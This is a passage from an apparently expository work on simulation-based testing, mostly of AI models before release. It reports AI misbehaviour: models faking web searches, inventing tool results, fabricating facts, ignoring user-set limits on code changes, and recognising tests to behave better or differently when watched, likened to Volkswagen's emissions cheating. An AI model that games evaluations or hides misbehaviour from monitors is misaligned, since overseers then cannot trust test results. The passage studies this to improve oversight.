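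Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used unusually detailed descriptions of people. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, starting with their life story. The participants then answered a long social survey, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later to show how consistent people's own responses are.

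To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript, the person's other survey answers, or both, and told it to imitate that person. They withheld the answers they wanted it to predict. These are the results from the current version of the paper, which uses a 2026 model:

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in games (0–1 scale) |
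|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Age, sex, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

People often quote an 85% figure from the first version of this work. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this means the simulation was 85% as accurate as participants were at reproducing their own answers, not that it got 85% of answers right.

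The interviews clearly helped the model predict opinions but did not help at all with the games, where the simulated players acted more like calculating money-maximisers than the real ones did. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to simulate reactions, because a person's choice in a game, unlike an opinion she already holds, depends on the incentives and on what she thinks the other player will do.

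In the five experiments, the simulations ranked the effects well by size, but even the best ones exaggerated them by a median factor of 4.9. The number of people an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned a real experiment from such a simulation could recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

#### Situations the model has not seen

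A language model may accurately predict the results of a famous survey or experiment because its training text included them. To avoid this, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with people who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. They gave those answers to a language model and compared each simulated person, or "digital twin", with the real one on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article.

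The twins scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy, barely above the 0.746 scored by a model given only basic demographic facts. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between individuals. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins estimated a group's average answer about as accurately as a survey of ten people would.

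The answers from Park and colleagues' more recent simulations matched the real person's more often than a generic person's, so newer models and better descriptions may have fixed part of this problem. But the two teams tested different things. Park and colleagues asked mostly about established attitudes to politics, religion and family, some of which had come up in the interviews, while many of Peng and colleagues' questions were about situations the participants had never described.

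In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) had more success with new situations by adding theory. They started with a game in which each player asks for an amount between 11 and 20 and wins a bonus by asking for exactly one less than the opponent. A player's choice depends on how many steps ahead she expects her opponent to think. Manning and Horton wrote instructions for simulated players with different depths of reasoning, and found the mixture that best matched the choices of fewer than 200 real players. They then created 883,320 new games, picked 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. With the instructions, the simulated players gave people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that the same model gave them without the instructions. The simulated players also predicted those choices better than standard game theory did.

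Manning and Horton chose their games at random from a set of 883,320, so their result should hold across the whole set. It does not extend to games outside the set, so the simulated players, like any other model, have a tested range. The test also covered only people's first attempts at a game, before they had learned from experience. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that language models could partly reproduce the spread of people's choices but not the strategic reasoning behind them. If so, the simulated players may stop matching real ones once players begin to adapt to each other, which is the situation that worried Lucas.

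For governments, the most relevant test is whether a model can predict how households respond to real events. In *HouseholdBench*, Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the past behaviour of American households and asked them to predict how those households responded to changes such as a tax rebate, a stimulus payment or a job loss. The best model's numerical errors were only 13.6% smaller than if it had predicted no response, so most of the error remained.

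Across the whole benchmark, the models did equally well on data released after their training ended, so they were probably not just remembering the answers. But this check cannot cover the 2001 rebates or the 2008 stimulus payments, which economists had written about for years before the models were trained. The benchmark also treats each household separately. If a million households spend their payments in the same month, prices may rise and the next household may respond differently.

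Simulated people can also fail on the most important question. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave language models some of each Taiwanese voter's survey answers and asked them to predict others. The best language model was right 52% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional statistical model trained on about 960 other voters. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, the language models averaged 23%, against 56% for the statistical model. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes language models hedge on such a sensitive subject.

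*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found simulated publics more polarised than real ones, with too little variety within each political party, and concluded that they are no substitute for a survey. For most purposes, researchers also have little need for a substitute, because asking people questions is cheap and harmless compared with crashing a car or overheating a reactor. Simulated respondents are more useful for testing a questionnaire or suggesting reactions that a researcher can then look for in real people.

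### A society that reorganises itself

Surveys of real people have limits too, because people can't reliably predict how they will live once a technology is everywhere. David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows which changes it needs. By the time its harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. A government could easily have restricted cars then, but had little reason to. The reasons became obvious decades later, after whole cities had grown up around driving.

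Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can still correct after discovering a mistake, since he did not think better forecasts would solve this problem. For example, a town can cancel a trial bus route within weeks but has to keep a motorway once it has built one.

The sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer argued in the 1990s that introducing some technologies is itself a kind of research, because developers can learn how these technologies behave only by using them, so society becomes the laboratory. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel later developed this idea into an ethics of experimental technology that sets conditions for when such experiments are acceptable.

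A company that admits it is running an experiment when it introduces a technology needs measurements from beforehand for comparison, someone to watch for harm and a way to stop. It has little reason to take those measurements if it believes it is selling a finished product.

#### Does only real use reveal the important effects?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further in The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, arguing that models, simulations and laboratory tests examine only a technology's direct effects, while most of the trouble comes from second-order effects, which appear once many people use it. Early critics of the car worried about exploding engines and failing brakes, while air pollution, traffic jams and long commutes came later. Technologies also interact in ways nobody foresees. Kelly concludes that people can judge a new technology reliably only by putting it to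 real use, so they should try a new idea immediately and never stop testing it.

He is right that a simulation cannot include a use that nobody has thought of, but an effect that appears only with widespread use may still be predictable. The exhaust from one car is harmless in an open street, and an engineer who has measured it can calculate what a million cars will emit. The problem of Waymo cars blocking streets during San Francisco's power cut was predictable in a similar way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 cars each send remote workers a request every five minutes, and the workers can answer 20 requests a minute. The cars send 100 a minute, so the backlog grows by 80 a minute. Anyone who had thought of simulating the whole fleet in a blackout could have found the problem without a trial on real streets.

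Drive-in cinemas and commuter suburbs are much harder to predict, because they depend on people inventing new ways to live. Kelly's argument is strong for effects like these and weak for effects that follow from multiplying something already measured. He accepts this in his own method, which begins with anticipation. There he gives models and simulations more weight than scenarios or science fiction, though he calls them partial, and he recommends asking what would happen if everyone had the technology for free. So his argument shows that people need to keep checking a technology after simulating it, but not that simulation is useless.

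Real use is not always a reliable test either. The Millennium Bridge's fault became obvious on the first day, but drivers burned leaded petrol for decades before most governments acted on the harm to children. In a large population, a slow or common harm is easy to miss without a comparison group. Kelly wants developers to monitor technologies constantly and compensate people quickly for any harm, but compensation cannot reverse brain damage or death.

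Collingridge's dilemma is also a problem for Kelly's advice to try things immediately. If second-order effects appear only when nearly everyone uses a technology, they appear when it is hardest to change. Releasing it in stages helps only if some sign of trouble appears while it still has few users.

A model can sometimes show which measurement will give early warning of a problem. Suppose the Millennium Bridge starts to sway badly when 160 people are on the deck, because its damping has fallen to zero. Engineers who let 80 people onto the bridge and watched the deck would see nothing wrong. If they measured the damping instead, they might find 8 units with the bridge empty, 6 with 40 people and 4 with 80. A straight line through those points reaches zero at 160, so they could stop the test well before that many people were on the deck. They would need real walkers to produce the effect,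 and the model to know that they should measure damping. Nobody has yet found a single measurement that gives such clear warning for a technology that changes how a whole society lives.

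## Testing an AI system in a simulated setting

Testers usually run the AI system itself and simulate only its surroundings, such as the people who write to it, the files it can open and the devices it can switch on. Engineers who simulate a spacecraft, by contrast, replace it with equations. If a bank plans to release a chatbot in June, it can run the same program with simulated customers in May. A flight simulator similarly puts a real pilot in a simulated aircraft.

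Running the real AI model in a simulated setting largely removes the problem of mechanism. Nobody can fully explain why a large language model produces a particular answer, but a tester who runs the model itself does not need equations that describe how it works. The simulated setting must still have environment fidelity, which means that the model has the same information and tools as it will in use. The test situations must also be representative, with each kind coming up about as often as it will in use.

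The tester also has to test the right combination of model and software. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish the model from its "harness", the software that gives it instructions, tools and permissions. The same model can behave differently in a different harness, so a test result applies to the combination. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that a tester who rewords the instructions or adds a tool is in effect testing a different system.

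### Replaying real conversations

AI companies have mostly tested new models with prompts chosen to be difficult. These tests can show that a model will misbehave in difficult cases, but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. A library of dangerous driving scenarios has the same limitation.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has tried to estimate those frequencies before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the company's method:

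1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Give these openings to the unreleased model and have it write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the list of behaviours and the instructions for recognising each one. The share of simulated replies that show a behaviour is the forecast.
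5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four successive models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done. Another language model graded the replies.

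One of the 20 behaviours, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, had surprised the company. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues later ran their search on simulated GPT-5.1 replies and found that the search would have revealed the behaviour before release.

### How good were the forecasts?

For many decisions, it would be enough to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with those from OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and cover only nine kinds of harmful content. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 cases (92%), and the older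 tests did so in 7 (54%).

The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods differed. In three of those, the older tests failed because they had produced no extremist content from any of the models and so could not register a change, not because they predicted the wrong direction. This is a weakness of small sets of difficult prompts, but it also means the older tests were further from guessing than 54% suggests.

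Also, the team could pick out the 13 cases only after release. Someone deciding whether to release a model does not yet know which rates will change substantially. Across all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and the older tests 16 times.

A company could also do no testing and assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. This was harder to beat. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

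| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast in the table is very accurate. The rate tripled, so a company that assumed no change would have been wrong by a factor of three. The last forecast is the worst of the 20, too low by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

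To compare the two methods overall, the team used a score that penalises a forecast for making the observed result improbable. If a behaviour occurs *K* times in *N* replies and the forecast rate was *p*, the penalty is:

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The simulation had a lower penalty than the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. This result did not support the team's preregistered hypothesis that the simulation would beat that assumption. The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours, and would have favoured the simulation if fabricated facts had been excluded. The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. So the method was most useful for behaviours whose rates had changed, and it added noise for the rest.

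OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) reports that its forecasts of how often behaviours would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5, which would be accurate enough for many purposes. It also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some of the behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, and any forecast that put them in roughly the right order would correlate well.

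#### Were they really predictions?

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when people had been using the model for over a month. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the new forecasts were still blind. The original forecasts were also no more accurate than assuming the rates would not change.

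After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the simulation with. They had recorded the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and had made an error in the estimates from the older tests. Correcting each mistake made the simulation look worse by comparison. It still predicted rates better than the older tests did, but they no longer count this as a confirmed prediction because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

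### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated surroundings are unfaithful or because people bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on openings from its own real conversations. Let *A* be its simulated rate of some behaviour on the old model's conversations, *B* its simulated rate on its own conversations, and *R* its real rate. Then:

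*A*/*R* = (*A*/*B*) × (*B*/*R*)

*A*/*B* measures the error due to the sample of conversations, because the model and the simulated surroundings are the same for both. The model and the kind of conversation are also the same for *B* and *R*, so *B*/*R* measures the error due to the surroundings.

Errors from unfaithful simulated surroundings and an unrepresentative sample of conversations can cancel out. Suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, and the simulated rate is 10 on new conversations and 18 on old ones. The forecast of 18 looks accurate, but only because the unfaithful surroundings halved the rate and the unrepresentative sample nearly doubled it.

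For GPT-5.4, flaws in the simulated surroundings caused most of the largest forecasting errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the main flaw was generating the simulated replies with different software from the live service, and says it has since fixed this. Web searches and other tools are also hard to reproduce because their results change from day to day.

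This is encouraging, because engineers can work on their software but cannot control what people will ask. Before a release, they can measure the error from the surroundings by using the current model to replay its own past conversations and comparing the result with what it really did. They can run the test *GPT-5.4 on its own conversations* only after people have started using GPT-5.4.

The sample of conversations may matter more for a model that can do something new. Williams and colleagues compared successive models with similar abilities, and warn against applying their results to a large jump in ability. Even with one model, misbehaviour rates drifted from week to week, and for the typical behaviour this drift was larger than the change from one model to the next. However, OpenAI had also adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks. The team now thinks it should have used only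 the most recent conversations.

### Could the model tell that it was a test?

Replaying real conversations should make a test harder to recognise, since real people wrote everything up to the reply. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each was real or a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out a reply, for statements that it was being tested and for any reasoning about its oversight or grading.

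The fresh copy classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests. According to OpenAI, it also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Reasoning about oversight appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in up to 76% of samples from tests of the model's honesty and obedience. On all three measures, the figures for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

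These results remove one important reason to expect different behaviour, though a model could still react to a difference it never mentions. According to one reply in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, make the model think of a test in both real and simulated conversations. A simulation with fewer such surprises could therefore seem slightly more real to the model than the live service.

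### Simulating the tools

Language models increasingly work as *agents*, which run commands, edit files and send requests as well as write replies. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result can affect what it does next. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, but recreating every file and website as it was on a particular day is impractical.

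OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model make up the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To make the responses plausible, they gave the second model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a third model a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. The third model picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

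The judge and the simulator in this test were both GPT-5.4, and the team had adjusted the simulator over eight rounds to fool the judge, so the two could easily overlook the same flaws. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that the value of learned simulators as evidence depends partly on how independent they are of the system under test. They add that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises. An engineer can look up the speeds at which an aerodynamic formula holds, but has no similar list of the commands to which a language model will invent believable responses.

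Better evidence, which does not depend on a judge's impression, comes from the team's replay of GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 itself. Most kinds of misbehaviour were about as common in the replays as in the real sessions.

OpenAI used the method before releasing the next model, GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 in simulated coding sessions, for example by ignoring limits the user had set on changes to the code. Nearly all of the misbehavior was minor. Both models reached the second-highest level of severity in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached the highest. The system card also describes the replay of ordinary conversations as "still experimental" and reports that the resulting estimates sometimes have significant biases.

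More capable models may also detect a simulation that seems realistic to current ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal the test, and that newer models are better at spotting them. The company says it must keep improving the simulation and checking its results against live use. A score of 49.5% against a GPT-5.4 judge is therefore weak evidence about what a much more capable model would notice.

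*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the online bank Nubank tests new versions of a customer-service agent in simulated conversations before any customer uses them. The agent chooses its tools as usual, but tools that would change an account return invented responses in the correct format. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and these tests have revealed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. The bank uses the results to reject or repair bad versions, but it decides whether to deploy a version based on tests with real customers. A simulation can work well for this kind of screening even if it doesn't accurately predict how often the agent will fail in real use.

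### How rare a behaviour can it find?

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. By the rule of three, a behaviour absent from a sample of 700,000 independent conversations probably occurs in fewer than 3 in 700,000 conversations overall, or about 0.0004%.

The team claimed much less than this. It set its detection threshold at 0.00286%, or about one conversation in 35,000. The rule of three assumes that an investigator will notice a single case, whereas the team assumed only that its search would notice a behaviour with at least ten. At the threshold rate, the expected number of cases is:

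700,000 × 0.0000286 ≈ 20

A behaviour with 20 expected cases has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team allowed for up to ten new behaviours, so the chance of missing at least one this way is at most 5%. If the team had been looking for only one behaviour and had needed to see it only once, about 100,000 conversations without it would have ruled out a rate of 0.003%.

The claim still depends on the search detecting every behaviour that occurs ten times. The only evidence from a real release that it can do this is that it would have found calculator hacking, which was unusually common. The search before release was also less sensitive, because the replay drew on only about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. A behaviour would have to occur at a rate of 0.01% to be expected twenty times in that sample.

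A behaviour with a rate below the threshold can still occur many times. At a rate of 0.002%, it would occur 20,000 times in a billion replies. That may be tolerable for a false claim to have searched the web, but not for instructions that help someone make a weapon. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more dangerous conversations in the sample and correcting for this afterwards, as engineers do with simulated traffic. Even this would miss a failure that depends on a new ability that none of the old conversations required. OpenAI therefore still uses testers who try to make its models misbehave.

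### Whose conversations, and who runs the test

The 1.3 million conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business customers, programmers who connect to the models through their own software, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. People with something to hide may be more likely to use a temporary chat, so the true rate of some behaviours could be higher than the study's "real" rate. The comparison after release would not reveal this, because it used the same filters.

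The simulation also ends after one reply. Simulating longer conversations did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but replaying old messages cannot show how people adapt to a new model. Users may start to write differently once they find that the model flatters them or will discuss a subject its predecessor avoided. Lucas objected for the same reason to economic models that held people's habits fixed.

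Both the forecasts and the real rates are counts of what the grading model flagged. If the grader misses a kind of deception both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate. For some behaviours, the grader has to read the chain of thought. A fabricated fact, for example, counts only if the model's reasoning indicates that it is untrue. OpenAI has reported that its later model GPT-6 Astra is less "monitorable" than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect from what the model writes as it works.

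OpenAI also built the models, chose the behaviours, ran the simulation and holds the data. It published an unfavourable result on its main hypothesis, which is a good sign, but outsiders cannot repeat the study. Williams and colleagues tried replacing the company's data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the company's recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent tester could use WildChat to spot a large problem, but not to check a company's precise claims. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reported that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four outside organisations access to some of its internal data and models, but complained that this was less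 access than the company had promised.

### Smart lights that were still on

When an AI system controls physical devices, its tester can directly compare the simulated surroundings with real ones. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) sent the same commands to smart lights in a simulated home and a real one, and pointed a camera at the real lights. In the main comparison, the commands came from a fixed script, so any difference was due to the surroundings and not to an AI agent's choices.

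The simulator passed all 240 trials. Whether the real home passed depended on what the team checked:

| What the team checked | Trials that passed in simulation but failed in the home |
|---|---|
| Reported completion, at the moment set for reading it | 240 of 240 |
| The light's reported state after the command | 20 of 240 |
| What the camera saw after the command | 42 of 240 |
| The final state, once everything had settled | 0 of 240 |

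The 42 failures on camera all occurred when the command was to turn a light off and the check came within a quarter of a second. The lights eventually went off. A tester would have judged the simulator perfect from the final state alone but useless from reported completion.

Zhan and colleagues chose lamps because a lamp that stays on for an extra fraction of a second is harmless, and they could not safely reproduce the same mistake with a heater. The delay matters more if an agent reads the old state and acts on it, for example by sending the command again or telling the owner it failed. When the team let an AI agent choose the commands, the camera recorded the same kind of failure in 12 of 32 trials.

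#### Clear, abstain or escalate

SimVerity makes one of three decisions for each question about each arrangement of devices. It *clears* the simulator's verdict if measurements in the real home support it, and *escalates* the case if trials that passed in simulation fail in the home. It *abstains* if the measurements are not good enough to tell.

Testers first have to show that the camera can distinguish a light that is on from one that is off. At midday and at dusk it sometimes could not, and the team discarded those sessions. Zhan and colleagues count a trial without usable footage as an abstention, whereas a careless tester might count it as a pass because nobody saw a failure. They also report the number of abstentions, which exposes a tester who achieves near-perfect agreement by dropping every difficult trial.

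The results illustrate all three decisions. The evidence supports clearing the simulator on whether a light eventually goes off, but escalating the question of whether it is off a tenth of a second after the command. At two other sites, the cameras were too slow to measure such short delays, so the team abstained on that question. Devices at those sites passed every check on their reported and final states, because their software reported a change only after the device had confirmed it. A simulator's reliability on reported states may therefore depend on a detail of one building's equipment, much as a solar plant's behaviour depends on its inverter settings.

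Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict which simulated passes would fail, so that a tester would not have to film every arrangement. They estimated the risk for each kind of check from earlier measurements, then applied the estimates to a new arrangement in which a door sensor controlled a lamp. The predictions did better than a simpler method that ignored what was being checked in all 11 test sessions. But when the team controlled the room's lighting, a table of each device's past delays did better than the predictions in seven of eight sessions. These results come from one home, so they show that such failures can be predictable, but not that these predictions will work elsewhere.

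A second simulator did not help. It could not represent the shortest delay, and on the 120 trials that both simulators could model, its results always matched those of the first. The camera recorded 21 failures among those trials, and neither simulator detected any of them. Two simulators may agree only because their designers made the same simplification, as can happen with separately written versions of a program.

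### Multiplying by a safety factor

If simulated failure rates tend to be too low, a tester could multiply the simulated rate *p* by a safety factor *n* to estimate the rate in use, as Reid and colleagues propose. The factor would be small for a well-checked simulation of a simple setting and larger for a complicated one, though they do not say how large.

The idea is better than taking the simulated rate at face value, but OpenAI's figures show how hard it is to choose *n*. A factor of 1.5 would have covered the typical error, while calculator hacking needed 21. If the company had applied 21 to every behaviour, it would have predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results in about 4.2% of replies, twenty times the real rate. Such forecasts might stop a company from ever releasing anything, or it might get used to ignoring them and lose the protection they were meant to provide.

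A tester could instead multiply the forecast for each behaviour by its own factor, the real rate divided by the simulated rate for the previous model. For harassment, the simulation gave GPT-5.2 a rate of 37.6 per 100,000, when the real rate was 56.0. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by 56.0/37.6 raises it from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the real 63.4. But for help with non-violent wrongdoing, the same method lowers the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, further from the real 11.4. Across the nine kinds of harmful content with published figures, it makes about as many forecasts worse as better.

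Multiplying the simulated failure rate by a correction factor also fails when the simulation produces no failures, because the result is always zero. The tester can instead start from the upper limit given by the rule of three, which is 3/240, or 1.25%, for the 240 smart-light trials. The camera showed failures in 17.5% of trials, so even this cautious limit would have needed a factor of 14. The limit would have needed no correction for the lights' final state, and the tester could not have worked out from the simulator how much correction either measure needed.

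Engineers can base safety factors for steel beams on many tests of real beams. The equivalent for AI would be a record, over many releases, of real failure rates divided by simulated ones. Williams and colleagues already have 60 such ratios, from 20 behaviours and three releases. If these were independent and the next release resembled the earlier ones, the largest ratio would be a defensible safety factor, by the same arithmetic that lets a nuclear engineer rely on 59 runs. But three releases of similar chatbots by one company provide much less information than 60 separate cases would, and none about, say, an agent that controls a heater. The developer of such an agent would have to start with a small number of real heaters and have someone watch them.

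## Where simulated tests of AI fall short, and what live evidence adds

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the emissions limit in laboratory tests but exceeded it on the road. In the laboratory test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds and barely touches the steering wheel. In its September 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that Volkswagen's software detected the test from the steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

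Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the test on rollers. A BMW with the same instruments generally stayed within the limit, so faulty instruments did not explain the high readings. The European Union has since added a similar road test to its approval process.

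Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

### Recognising a test

An early sign that AI models can recognize tests came in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote, during a test of whether it could find information, that it might be taking a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists this among several such findings. Needham and colleagues then measured the ability directly, in a study described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. They gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts.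 The models also misclassified many real transcripts as tests.

Asking a model whether it is being tested hints that it might be, so testers also count how often it raises the possibility unprompted. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. Forkast gives a figure of 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the next model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

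The low figure for GPT-5.6 Sol may mean only that it wrote less about recognising tests, not that it recognised fewer of them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found patterns of internal activity in six smaller models that distinguish tests from real use, but these patterns did not match what the models wrote. In one family of models, the pattern already existed after the first stage of training, when a model only learns to continue text. It grew stronger as the developers trained the model on examples of good answers, then levelled off.

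### Behaving differently because of it

Recognition alone does not spoil a test. Suppose a model believes it is being tested in a fraction *r* of cases. It misbehaves at rate *m*₁ in those cases and *m*₀ in the others, so its overall rate is:

*r m*₁ + (1 − *r*) *m*₀

In an invented example, *m*₁ is 0.1% and *m*₀ is 2%. If the model suspects a test in 80% of test cases and 10% of real ones, testers will measure a rate of 0.48%, while the real rate is 1.81%. The gap of 1.33 percentage points is the difference in suspicion multiplied by the difference in behaviour, (0.8 − 0.1) × (2% − 0.1%). It disappears if the model is equally suspicious in both settings or behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

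OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly distinguishes "metagaming", which is any reasoning about grading or monitoring, from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

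The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change whether the model believes it is being tested but keep the task the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to follow rules against deception. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions, such as lying or withholding information, fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in one of them, o3. But the training also made the models write more about being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the chain of thought and rarer when they added them, so part of the improvement may appear only in tests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the head of Apollo says that some of this training at least doubled how often the model showed awareness of being tested.

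It would be convenient if models always behaved better in tests, because testers could then treat every result as a lower limit on misbehaviour. A study by the OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen, published in November 2026, found the opposite. They compared six models on a test of whether an agent respects warnings, and matched the test with roughly similar situations in real coding sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the results:

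| Measure | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which the model wrote that it was being tested | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |
| Success at respecting warnings | 10.2–37.4 points lower than in real use | – |

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test help to explain this. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. A model on guard against planted instructions may mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it. Still, OpenAI points out that the models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for ranking the models, even though it gave the wrong rates.

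In another experiment, Ray, Srivastava and colleagues told ten models whether anyone might monitor their answers. They gave the models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required them to set aside a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might be watching, according to Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*. The average difference ranged from about 5 percentage points in one model to 50 in another. These were mostly older or smaller models, and an explicit statement about monitoring is a much stronger cue than a slightly odd file. But because the effect varied tenfold, a correction measured on one model may be useless for another.

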